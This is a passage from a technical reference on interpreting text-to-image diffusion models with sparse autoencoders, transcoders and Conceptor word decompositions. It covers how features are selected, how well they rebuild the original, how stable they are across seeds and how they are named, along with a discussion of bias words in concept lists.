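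Surkov and colleagues tried several values of $k$. Their first working SAEs had $k=10$, and the best ones had $k=160$, which allows about 3% of the features to be active at each location. Most of the features they picture and describe come from the $k=10$ SAEs, but they measured editing with the $k=160$ SAEs. The readable examples are therefore not direct evidence about the SAEs that performed best.

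Each location has its own coefficients, so each feature has a 16 × 16 map of numbers. On a 512 × 512 image, each cell of the map covers 32 × 32 pixels. The map can be enlarged and laid over the image in colour to show where the feature is active. When Surkov and colleagues asked for a film-like picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, one feature of down.2.1 matched the umbrellas and tents, and another matched the chains of lights in the background. According to the project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the maps for down.2.1 and up.0.1 tend to be scattered, while those for mid.0 and up.0.0 concentrate on smaller areas.

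A map shows where a feature is active, which may not be the part of the picture the feature describes. The transformer layers inside each block mix information across the grid through self-attention, so the vector at one location can carry information about other locations, as well as its own position. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a vector's row and column from the input to each block, with 96% to 99% accuracy, although SDXL Turbo has no explicit position signal for its grid. This position information may explain how a feature for the image border can exist.

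### Text encoder, U-Net or diffusion transformer

A researcher can also train an SAE on the text encoder. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) did this at the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder. They tested six layers and chose the one that worked best for removing celebrities from images. The SAE's coefficients belong to the prompt's 77 token positions instead of to image locations. The encoder runs once per prompt, before denoising starts, so the features stay the same through all denoising steps. Training took about two hours, and the same SAE serves every celebrity in the study.

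A dictionary trained on the text encoder describes only what the encoder passes on. It can't show where in the picture the content appears, or whether the denoising network uses it. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) argue that interventions confined to the text encoder are also weaker against adversarial prompts, which can exploit representations deeper in the model. They train their dictionary on activations from the cross-attention blocks of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5, collected at every denoising step.

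A diffusion transformer has no downsampling and upsampling halves, so its structure gives less guidance on which layer to choose. For FLUX.1[schnell], Surkov and colleagues chose layer 18 because its activations were larger than those of other layers and intervening on it changed the images a great deal in exploratory tests. They trained the dictionary on the layer's update to the image stream, using a random tenth of the 64 × 64 locations for each of a million prompts. The map of each feature is finer than in SDXL Turbo. But the text stream also changes from block to block, so a dictionary trained on the image stream covers only the image side of the exchange between text and image.

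In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) trained TopK SAEs across layers, denoising steps and model designs. The method works in all of these settings, but each feature is specific to the setting where it was learned. For example, the "tiger" features in the text encoder and in up.0.1 are different vectors and may have different effects.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network but not how the network computed it. Suppose a "stop sign" feature is active before a layer and a "red" feature after it. To connect the two, a researcher has to follow the signal through the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the sublayer that processes each position separately with thousands of neurons. This is difficult because, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains, an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, and each neuron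 applies its own nonlinear function.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the input activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The path through the MLP then runs through a few active features, and a researcher can calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one. Mazur and colleagues use these calculations to trace circuits in FLUX.1[schnell].

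They trained one transcoder for each of the first 16 blocks and each of the two streams, 32 in all, with 49,152 features apiece. Their transcoders also receive the denoising step $t$. A small network turns $t$ into two vectors, a scale and a shift, which adjust the MLP input $x$ before encoding:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\odot\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big)+\text{shift}(t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. The MLP has no such input, but the activations that reach it change a lot between a noisy latent and a nearly finished one. The adjustment lets the same feature detect its content at both stages.

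Mazur and colleagues checked whether this is necessary by retraining the transcoders for two layers without it. Removing it made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream of layer 12, the version without it needed 109 active features per position instead of 23 to reach the same error. However, FLUX.1[schnell] pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text vectors used in training come from padding. Some of the benefit in the text stream could therefore come from describing padding at different steps.

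The three kinds of dictionary differ mainly in size and in what they decompose:

| | SAE for SDXL Turbo | SAE for FLUX.1[schnell] | Transcoder for FLUX.1[schnell] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Surkov and colleagues | Surkov and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues |
| What it rebuilds | Update of one block | Update of layer 18, image stream | Output of one MLP, image or text stream |
| Length of the vector | 1,280 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
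| Features | 5,120 | 12,288 | 49,152 |
| Sparsity rule | TopK | TopK | L1 |
| Active features per position | 10 (first version) or 160 (best) | 20 | 23 to 605 on average |
| Training vectors | 384 million | About 410 million | About 256 million |
| Denoising steps in training | One | One | Four |

The wide range for the transcoders comes from the L1 penalty, which penalizes activity but doesn't fix the number of active features. Mazur and colleagues made the penalty six times as large for the image stream as for the text stream, because a low penalty on both left too many features active in the image stream and a high one ruined the reconstruction in the text stream.

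At equal sparsity, their transcoders reconstructed the MLP output about as well as SAEs of the same design. But a transcoder learns only to match the MLP's inputs with its outputs, so it could compute the right output differently from the MLP's neurons. The traced connections would then describe the transcoder more than the model.

### Picking out the features of one concept

A finished dictionary identifies its features by number, without labels. The 32 transcoders have about 1.6 million features in total, and Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them. Finding the features for "bear" therefore requires a way to search.

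One way is to compare prompts that differ in a single respect. Mazur and colleagues contrasted "a room with a cat" with "a room without a cat" and found a feature of the text stream that is active on "without" and also on "empty". Shivam and colleagues do the same on a larger scale, with 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. For Barack Obama, they split the prompts into those that mention him and all the others, and calculate for each feature

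$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}-\lambda\,\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{with}}+\sigma_i^{\text{without}}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's average coefficient in each group, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $\lambda$ sets how much activity on other prompts lowers the score, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are averaged over the token positions. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and one feature averages 2.0 on prompts with Obama and 0.1 on prompts without him, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. Its score is 1.9/0.5 = 3.8. Another feature averages 5.0 on prompts with Obama and 4.0 on prompts about other people, with standard deviations of 1.0 in both groups. Its score is 0.5, although it is more active on Obama than the first feature. It might stand for portraits or famous people, and removing it would damage images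 of other celebrities too.

Cassano and colleagues work with images and use a score from SAeUron, an earlier SAE method for removing concepts. It compares shares of the total activity instead of raw averages:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{concept})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{concept})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{other})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{other})}$$

A feature that supplies 6% of the activity in pictures of bears and 1% in other pictures scores 0.05. Each denoising step has a separate score, since a feature may respond to bears only late in the process. Surkov and colleagues apply a similar formula to a pair of pictures in their editing benchmark, RIEBench. They exclude the background by counting only the locations inside an outline of, for example, the pig in one picture and the rabbit in the other.

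All these scores measure association, and they depend on what the concept is compared with. A feature for fur or forests will score high for "bear" if the other pictures show buildings, but not if they show dogs and wolves in a forest. Shivam and colleagues compare Obama with 99 other celebrities, so features common to all celebrities score low, but a feature for politicians could still score well if most of the others are actors and singers.

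### Tying features to concepts during training

Even a good score often finds several features for one concept, because ordinary SAE training has no reason to keep a concept in one place. Supervised SAEs use labels to prevent this. Cassano and colleagues first train a normal TopK SAE. They then assign each concept to the feature with the highest score for it and continue training with an extra loss:

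$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The variable $v$ is the assigned feature's value before the TopK rule, and the loss applies whenever the concept is present. The loss is 0.69 at $v=0$ and falls to 0.05 at $v=3$, so training makes the "bear" feature strongly active on bears. Another term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features. The labels come from the prompts that generated the images, so the images need no separate labeling.

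To remove bears, a user changes one coefficient instead of searching through combinations, which cut the number of settings to try by 97% compared with SAeUron. But the assignment loss rewards activity when the concept is present without penalizing it when the concept is absent, so keeping the "bear" feature inactive elsewhere depends on the other losses and the TopK rule. The labels may also be coarse, because each training example is the vector at one location, while the prompt describes the whole picture. A patch of sky behind a bear presumably also counts as "bear".

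*SAEmnesia*'s one-to-one rule may also be too strict. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) argues that fine-grained or composite content can require several features. Its method allows many features per concept and adds a contrastive loss that separates the activity patterns of different concepts.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, drop the encoder. They wrote roughly 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a gun", and took their embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each attribute has ten coefficients, which are zero in every prompt without that attribute and take the same learned values in every prompt with it. Training fits these values and a decoder to the embeddings. It needs no sparsity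 penalty, because the attributes in each prompt already determine which coefficients are zero. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

The dictionary then contains exactly the attributes on the list, and El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't discover new ones. Without an encoder, it also can't decompose an embedding unrelated to the training prompts. When an ordinary SAE learns a feature for bears without being given the concept, this suggests that bears are a natural unit in the activations. A supervised SAE's bear feature is weaker evidence of that, because "bear" was on the list.

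## How well the features rebuild the original

If a decomposition accounts for what the model stores, the sum of its features should be able to replace the original. The original can be an activation, a single picture or the whole range of pictures that the model generates for a concept. For an activation, researchers compare the original vector with the rebuilt one. For a single picture, they generate it again from the decomposition with the same seed and compare it with the original. For the range, they compare a large set of original pictures with a large set of rebuilt ones, without matching pictures by seed.

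Features that rebuild the original well by one measure can do badly by another. A word mix for "snake" could match the original prompt's proportions of green and brown snakes but still draw a green snake where the original prompt drew a brown one. An SAE could also rebuild an activation with a small error and still change the picture, if later layers respond strongly to the missing part.

### Rebuilding pictures from words

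Chefer and colleagues tested Conceptor on 188 concepts. They drew 100 at random from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday concepts, and added 30 elaborate prompts such as "The Renaissance Astronaut", 28 professions, and ten each of emotions, actions and common animals or vehicles. For each concept, they generated two pictures from each of 100 test seeds, one with the concept's name in the prompt and one with the pseudo-token. They compared the pictures in each pair using CLIP similarity and LPIPS, and the two full sets using FID.

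No earlier method did the same job, so the researchers adapted six others for comparison. Two use the captioning model BLIP-2. The sentence version writes one caption for the average of the training pictures. The token version writes a caption for every picture and builds a pseudo-token from the caption words, each weighted by how often it occurs. PEZ, from the paper *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, searches for a prompt made of real tokens that reproduces the training pictures.

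The other three methods work inside the U-Net. Chefer and colleagues collected its activations while the model generated the training pictures, and summarized them with 50 vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the 50 perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows only positive parts with positive weights, so they first had to discard all negative activations. K-means sorts the activations into 50 clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster. At test time, the model generated the concept from its normal prompt, but the program replaced the U-Net's activations with their reconstructions.

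| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID, all concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| BLIP-2 sentence | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| BLIP-2 token | 66.3 | 0.60 | 46.6 |

Conceptor has the best score in every column. Its lead over PCA in CLIP similarity is only 3.2 points, while the scores of individual concepts have a standard deviation of about 8 for both methods. Its lead in FID is much clearer. Chefer and colleagues also measured an FID of 7.1 between the training and test pictures, both generated from the concepts' own names. Conceptor's 9.8 is not far above that, so as a set its pictures look a lot like another batch from the original prompts.

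The match for individual pictures is weaker, since an LPIPS of 0.44 is far from zero. PEZ has a better FID than PCA, but PCA stays closer to the individual pictures. This makes sense because PCA keeps the original prompt and only loses information inside the U-Net, whereas PEZ has to find a new prompt.

For the same reason, the table doesn't establish that words describe concepts better than directions in the U-Net do. With enough components, PCA would reproduce every picture exactly, so its score depends on the limit of 50. That limit also affects the two methods differently, because PCA computes new coefficients for every activation, while Conceptor uses one set of 50 for the whole concept. PEZ and the BLIP-2 versions are fairer comparisons because, like Conceptor, they replace the prompt. Conceptor beats them by a wide margin, and many of PEZ's tokens are unreadable. For "rapper", PEZ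 gave "marin", "prodigy", "sturridge" and "noneeminem".

The model predicts noise better with the pseudo-token than with the concept's name. Chefer and colleagues measured this on 100 new pictures of each concept, with fresh noise at every denoising step. The error ranges from about 0.8 to 0.001 depending on the step, so they subtracted the error that a random token gives. The difference between the pseudo-token and the name was statistically significant.

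The concept's name can fail to rebuild a picture it produced, because it produced that picture from a particular noise pattern and the test adds a different one. When Chefer and colleagues added new noise to a picture of a nurse and let the model remove it with the original prompt, the model sometimes added a hat or a face mask, or turned the picture black and white. With the pseudo-token, it kept the original features in those cases. The pseudo-token therefore seems to specify details that the word "nurse" leaves open, and removing a word from it tests the pseudo-token, not the original prompt.

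### Rebuilding activations

The usual score for an SAE is explained variance. Surkov and colleagues measured it on SDXL Turbo with 100 random captions and a single denoising step. They also replaced one block's update with its reconstruction, let the model finish the picture and compared the result with the original. This second test shows how much an error in the activation matters for the picture. With 5,120 features, they found:

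| Block | Explained variance with 5, 10 and 20 active features | LPIPS with 5, 10 and 20 active features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 68%, 74%, 79% | 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 |
| mid.0 | 51%, 59%, 67% | 0.18, 0.16, 0.13 |
| up.0.0 | 57%, 64%, 71% | 0.20, 0.16, 0.13 |
| up.0.1 | 60%, 67%, 74% | 0.18, 0.15, 0.11 |

Within each block, more active features give a better fit and a smaller change in the picture. A larger dictionary helps too. With ten active features, enlarging the dictionary from 640 to 5,120 features raised the explained variance of down.2.1 from 63% to 74%, because there were more features to choose from at each location.

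Very different dictionaries can reach similar scores, which give almost no reason to prefer one over another. In down.2.1, a dictionary of 640 features with 20 active per patch explained 70% of the variance, and one of 5,120 features with only 5 active explained 68%. The first would describe a patch of tiger fur with 20 features that presumably serve many other purposes, and the second would use 5 features that are more specialized.

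Explained variance is also a poor guide for comparing blocks. The reconstruction of down.2.1 has the highest explained variance at every setting, yet it changes the picture most. With 20 active features, it explains 79% of the variance but changes the picture more than the reconstruction of mid.0 with 5 active features, which explains 51%. One reason could be that down.2.1 affects the composition, so a small error there can move or resize whole objects. Explained variance is also relative to how much each block's activations vary, so a block with large updates can have a high percentage and still leave a large absolute error.

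To keep reconstruction errors out of their interventions, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's direction to the original activation or subtract it. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild stays in the network.

Transcoders rebuild the MLP's output about as well as SAEs do, although they receive only its input. Mazur and colleagues tested this in blocks 6, 12 and 18 of FLUX.1[schnell]. For each block and stream, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs with increasing sparsity penalties and otherwise identical designs. At the same number of active features, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or slightly better in all six combinations of block and stream.

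The part that the transcoders miss still matters. Mazur and colleagues traced what activates a feature in the image stream back through the earlier layers. Earlier features accounted for 46%, error terms for 30% and the model's initial input for 12%, and simplifying the result removed the rest. The error terms include both what the transcoders failed to rebuild and features that the search skipped to save computation. For features in the text stream, earlier features accounted for 84%.

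### A near-perfect score with few features in use

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest comparison of dictionaries for image generators. It compares 150 SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that can generate a picture in one step. The SAEs cover five layers of each model, the three sparsity rules (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the activations or setting the initial offset. Each SAE has 18,432 features.

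One TopK SAE, trained on layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, reached an explained variance of 0.9997. But only 1.5% of its features, or about 280, had been active at least once in the last 256,000 training vectors. To see whether the features were active often enough for people to study examples of them, Xu and colleagues sampled 184 from the dictionary. Only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 test pictures.

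The formula may explain part of the high score. The version of explained variance given at the start of this reference compares the SAE with always answering with the average activation. Xu and colleagues instead pool all the numbers in all the vectors and measure their spread around one overall average. Suppose there are only two activations, $(101,0)$ and $(99,0)$. Always answering with $(100,0)$ scores zero under the earlier formula, since it captures none of the difference between the two. Under the pooled formula, it scores

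$$1-\frac{0.5}{2500.5}\approx 0.9998$$

because the large gap between the first number and the second counts as variation. An SAE can reproduce that gap with its constant offset alone, without any features. If a few positions in a layer's vectors always hold large values, almost any SAE will get a high score on that layer.

This can't explain differences between SAEs trained on the same layer. At layer 2 of SANA-Sprint, two TopK SAEs had the same explained variance (0.9958) and the same number of active features per vector (64), even though one had 35% of its features in use and the other 98%. Their settings differed only in the starting value of the offset, which was the mean of the activations for one and their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them) for the other. Xu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the gap in feature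 use could be due to chance.

Choosing a layer by explained variance would be even worse. In all 30 comparisons of SAEs with the same settings, the SAE at layer 26 had lower explained variance than the one at layer 2 but more of its features in use. Xu and colleagues note that Shabalin and colleagues also found high explained variance alongside many inactive features in FLUX.1.

Some features that seem unused may just be rare. The window of 256,000 vectors holds as many vectors as about 62 Nitro-1-PixArt pictures, so a feature for saxophones could easily be inactive throughout. The test with example pictures is also strict, because a feature has to be active in 6.4% of them. For one TopK SAE at layer 14, 40% of the sampled features had enough examples among 1,000 pictures, while 67% of all its features had enough among 10,000. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all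 the features in other dictionaries of the same size were in use by the same measure.

### Several exact descriptions of one vector

As noted earlier, one vector can have several exact decompositions, and which one the training finds can decide the result of an ablation. Take a vocabulary of three words with the embeddings $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and $w_3=(1,1)$, and the pseudo-token $(0.8,0.5)$. It has at least two exact descriptions:

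$$(0.8,\,0.5) = 0.8\,w_1+0.5\,w_2 = 0.3\,w_1+0.5\,w_3$$

The model receives the same vector whether it is described with $w_1$ and $w_2$ or with $w_1$ and $w_3$. Removing $w_2$ from the first description changes the pseudo-token to $(0.8,0)$, but removing it from the second changes nothing because its coefficient is already zero.

There are many more possibilities, because

$$(0.8-s)\,w_1+(0.5-s)\,w_2+s\,w_3$$

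gives the same vector for every $s$ between 0 and 0.5. The coefficient of $w_2$ can therefore have any value from 0 to 0.5. Preferring the shortest list doesn't settle the matter, because the two descriptions above have two words each. An L1 penalty would choose $w_1$ and $w_3$, whose coefficients add up to 0.8 instead of 1.3. But this preference comes from the penalty and isn't evidence about how the model represents the concept.

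Conceptor has far more freedom than this. With 5,000 words and 1,024 numbers per embedding, its coefficients can change in at least 3,976 independent ways without changing the sum, as long as no coefficient becomes negative. Chefer and colleagues argue that the coefficient network and the sparsity loss still lead to a stable list.

An SAE's encoder calculates the coefficients with a fixed formula, so the SAE gives only one description of each vector. But another training run could produce a different encoder and dictionary with the same explained variance. For both methods, the practical test is to train again and check which features reappear.

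### Training again from another seed

In the two repeat runs of Conceptor described earlier, about 80% of the top 10 words, 71% of the top 25 and 58% of all 50 recurred for concrete concepts. The figures for abstract concepts were seven or eight points lower. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, since two random lists of 50 words from a vocabulary of 5,000 would share half a word on average. The count treats synonyms as different words, so the lists may overlap more in meaning than in wording.

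Chefer and colleagues describe these words as present in all the runs, but the percentages are averages of two comparisons, and the share of words present in all three runs could be much lower. If two lists each share 8 of their 10 words with the original, as few as 6 words may be in all three. For the full lists of 50 words, the averages for concrete concepts are consistent with anywhere from about 8 to 29 words being in all three. Both the training pictures and the starting weights changed between runs, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

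The evidence for SAEs comes from other kinds of models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed for the starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

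Features that don't reappear in other runs may matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each SAE feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run, again in language models. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each added little and responded mostly to rare surface details of the text. They also found that groups of unstable features can span the same small region of activation space in every run, even though each run divides that region differently. For example, any two different directions in a plane can describe it equally well.

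Some evidence also comes from vision encoders, which turn an existing picture into vectors rather than generate a new one. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied two of them, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained SAEs from five seeds in each of three settings, then matched features one-to-one between SAEs so that the paired decoder directions were as similar as possible overall. Li removed each feature in a pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change.

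| Setting | Variance left unexplained | Active features per vector | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 0.105 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 0.096 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 0.045 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Within each setting, the unexplained variance differed by at most 0.001 between seeds, so the SAEs rebuilt the activations equally well. Yet removing what looked like the same feature often had a different effect. Fewer pairs passed in the settings with more active features per vector, but those settings also differed in layer, encoder or dictionary size, so the cause isn't clear. The passes are unlikely to be luck, because none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li assigned the partners at random.

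Two features with similar decoder directions can still fail, because they can add the same vector in different parts of a picture. Li showed this by copying each SAE and swapping the encoder settings among the copy's features. Every feature kept its decoder direction but became active in different places, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

Li's results also limit how much the finding about shared regions helps. If a second SAE had only split a feature into several parts, a combination of the second SAE's features should reproduce the effect of removing the original. Li fitted combinations of all its features, but the number of passes rose only slightly, for example from 304 to 345 of 2,560 pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2. Two SAEs may cover the same region of activation space and still differ in when their features are active there. However, Li trained on only 4,000 pictures per setting, or about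 a million vectors for DINOv2, compared with 384 million vectors per block for SDXL Turbo. More data might make the features more stable.

No published work appears to have retrained a text-to-image model's SAE from several seeds and compared the features. It is therefore unclear whether a feature for tiger stripes found in one SDXL Turbo SAE would appear again if the SAE were retrained with a different seed. Many of these SAEs use TopK, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable across seeds in language models.

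## What features respond to, and how people judge them

An SAE feature comes without a description, even if it reappears in every training run, so researchers have to work out what it responds to. They usually start by running the model unchanged, recording where each feature is active and looking for what those places have in common. Conceptor's features are words and need no naming, but people can still judge whether the words fit the pictures.

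### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

To find out what a feature responds to, people usually generate many pictures, pick those in which the feature has its highest coefficients, and mark where it is active. A person or a vision-language model then describes what the marked areas share. If the top pictures show tigers, zebras and striped shirts, with only the stripes marked, "stripes" is a sensible name for the feature.

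For each feature, Xu and colleagues keep the 64 patches that activate it most strongly, with at most one from each picture, so a single picture full of stripes can't supply all the examples. They then average the patches' SigLIP 2 embeddings instead of describing the patches in words. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 places pictures and text in one vector space, so a user can search the dictionary with a phrase. A search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses of any colour, so they also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching.

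The images that activate a feature can mislead people about its meaning when two properties usually occur together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found SAE features in vision encoders that were active on nearly the same images and regions but had different meanings, such as one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density.

They also tested how well a text description or a set of top images helps predict a feature's activity. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra one or the other and asked which of two new images activated the feature more. The two images were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature. Guessing would score 50%. Depending on the encoder and the image collection, the model scored 59% to 74% with descriptions and 61% to 75% with top images. Adding images with low activity to the top images raised the scores to 68% to 77%, presumably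 because they show the limits of what the feature responds to. Descriptions worked worst on collections of birds and cars, where the categories differ only in detail.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026) instead name a vision encoder's features by their effects. They give the encoder an empty image, switch on a feature and prompt the attached language model to describe the image. Their best explanations came from combining this method with the images that activate the feature most strongly.

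### Automated scores for FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues automated the naming of features in layer 18 of FLUX.1[schnell]. Their TopK SAE had about 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active at each location. They showed Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that activated a feature most strongly, with the active areas painted blue, and asked it to describe a common pattern. They then showed it one marked image at a time and asked it to rate the description's accuracy from 0 to 1, with instructions to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores.

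They compared the SAE with the network's own MLP neurons and with a dictionary built by ITDA, a method Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) developed for language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. An ITDA dictionary consists of stored activations. The method reconstructs each new activation from those already in the dictionary, and adds the new activation if the error is above a threshold. Building a dictionary this way took about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. Each entry also has a natural label, the prompt and token it came from.

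ITDA finds the coefficients without an encoder. It picks the stored vector that best matches the activation, subtracts that vector multiplied by its coefficient, and repeats this on the remainder. Suppose the activation is $(1.3,1.6)$ and the stored vectors are $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(1,0)$. The first vector matches best, and its dot product with the activation, 2.06, becomes its coefficient. Subtracting $2.06\cdot(0.6,0.8)$ leaves $(0.064,-0.048)$. The second vector then gets the coefficient 0.064, which leaves $(0,-0.048)$. Shabalin and colleagues used a related procedure on FLUX.1.

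The SAE and ITDA features received similar scores. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few, which were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning, scored extremely high. The scores are published as histograms without averages, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. The comparison also leaves out features that were never active.

A high score shows that a description fits the feature's strongest examples, but not that the feature is inactive elsewhere, because the test included no pictures without the feature. "Hats" would fit every top picture of a feature that responds only to red hats. The same model also wrote and judged the descriptions, so it may repeat its own mistakes. Shabalin and colleagues warn that the procedure may favour simple properties such as colour.

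Visual inspection also showed a difference that the scores did not capture. ITDA features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. Both kinds can be easy to describe, but a feature for "blue" is much less useful for understanding how the model represents a face.

### Predicting the layout during the first denoising step

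In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) avoided using language models to name features. They argue that these models miscount objects, misjudge spatial relations and mention things that aren't there. Running them on many pictures per feature is also expensive, and they note that Surkov and colleagues used only a few dozen.

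Their alternative uses vision models that detect and outline objects. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared each outline with the area where a feature was active. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the IoU was above 0.5, the feature received the object's name, and one feature could receive several names. This method works on a large scale, but it gives poor names to features for moods, or for positions such as the left edge of an object.

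They used these names to test how early the features reveal the layout of the finished picture. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation. For each location, they took the most active features and averaged the word embeddings of their names. A location counted as "church" if this average was close enough to the embedding of "church". They compared the area covered by these locations with the outline of the church in the finished picture, and did the same for the other nouns in 5,000 new prompts.

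Activations from the middle block of the U-Net, recorded during the first denoising step, gave an average IoU of about 0.26. If the predicted and actual areas are the same size, each covers about 41% of the other. The prediction is rough, but the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognizable at that point. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle of the process. Later maps were more specific. In one example, the area for "church" no longer included the doors and windows, perhaps because those locations now had more specific features.

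An IoU of 0.26 would be easier to interpret next to the score of a simple guess, such as always marking the centre of the picture, where many objects are. Tinaz and colleagues used the DDIM sampler, which normally adds no noise after the start, so the prompt and the initial noise already determine the whole picture. The existence of this information is therefore less surprising than how early named features reveal it.

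The features could be active where the noise makes a church likely without helping to put the church there. Tinaz and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they tested the features' influence by editing them in separate experiments.

### What people said about Conceptor's words

Chefer and colleagues asked people to judge Conceptor's word lists. They drew eight concepts at random, two each from professions, abstract concepts, basic concepts and complex prompts. For each concept, participants saw six pictures and three texts: Conceptor's list, a BLIP-2 caption and the tokens found by PEZ. They had to choose the text that best captured all the features in the pictures.

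| Text | Share of 160 responses |
|---|---|
| Conceptor | 70% |
| BLIP-2 caption | 26.9% |
| PEZ | 3.1% |

This is good evidence that people find the lists more informative than the two alternatives. But the alternatives were weak, as their texts for "rapper" showed. The request to capture *all* the features also favours longer, more varied texts. With only eight concepts, the share could be quite different for another set of concepts.

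The participants compared words with pictures, so their answers can't show whether the model uses the words. Someone unfamiliar with Stable Diffusion could look at six pictures of a village and write "peasant, countryside, farming". That list might win the same vote without containing any information about the model's internal vectors. The study didn't test whether people could predict a new picture from a list, or what would happen if a word were missing.

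### Social biases in the word lists

Some of Conceptor's lists contain words that suggest social biases:

| Concept | Words |
|---|---|
| Journalist | refugee, stranger, jews |
| Secretary | wife, girl, ladies, womens |
| Drinking | blonde, millennials, cheating |
| Opera singer | fat, overweight, obese |
| Pastor | Nigerian |

Anyone can check whether a model associates "secretary" with women by generating a hundred images of secretaries and counting the women. Chefer and colleagues are more interested in associations that may not be visible in the images, such as the link between "journalist" and "jews". If the model does make this link, an audit of the images alone could miss it.

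The harder a link is to see, the more the claim depends on the word list alone. Since similar words tend to get similar coefficients, a word may be on the list partly because of its neighbours in the embedding space. Much of the full lists also changed between repeat runs. A single appearance of "jews" on a list is therefore weak evidence.

A word may also add something other than its ordinary meaning, as with "link" in the mix for "bridge". "Refugee" might add a dusty street or a crowd to a picture of a journalist rather than reflect an assumption about who journalists are. Researchers have to change the word's coefficient and compare the pictures to find out. Chefer and colleagues suggest reducing bias by lowering the coefficients of such words, which works only if the words influence the picture.

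### Finding rare attributes

In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to look for attributes that a model represents but rarely generates. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on the middle of the U-Net. This type of SAE learns to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity at once. They used only the coarsest level, because finer levels often split one concept into many parts.

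For each prompt, they gave every feature a minority score:

$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i)$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the share of pictures in which the feature is active, and $d_i$ is the distance between the average CLIP embedding of all the pictures and an average that gives more weight to pictures where the feature is more active. Both numbers are rescaled from 0 to 1. A feature with $\nu_i=0.1$ and $d_i=0.8$ scores 0.72. With $d_i=0.1$ it would score only 0.09, so the score helps filter out rare features that are just noise.

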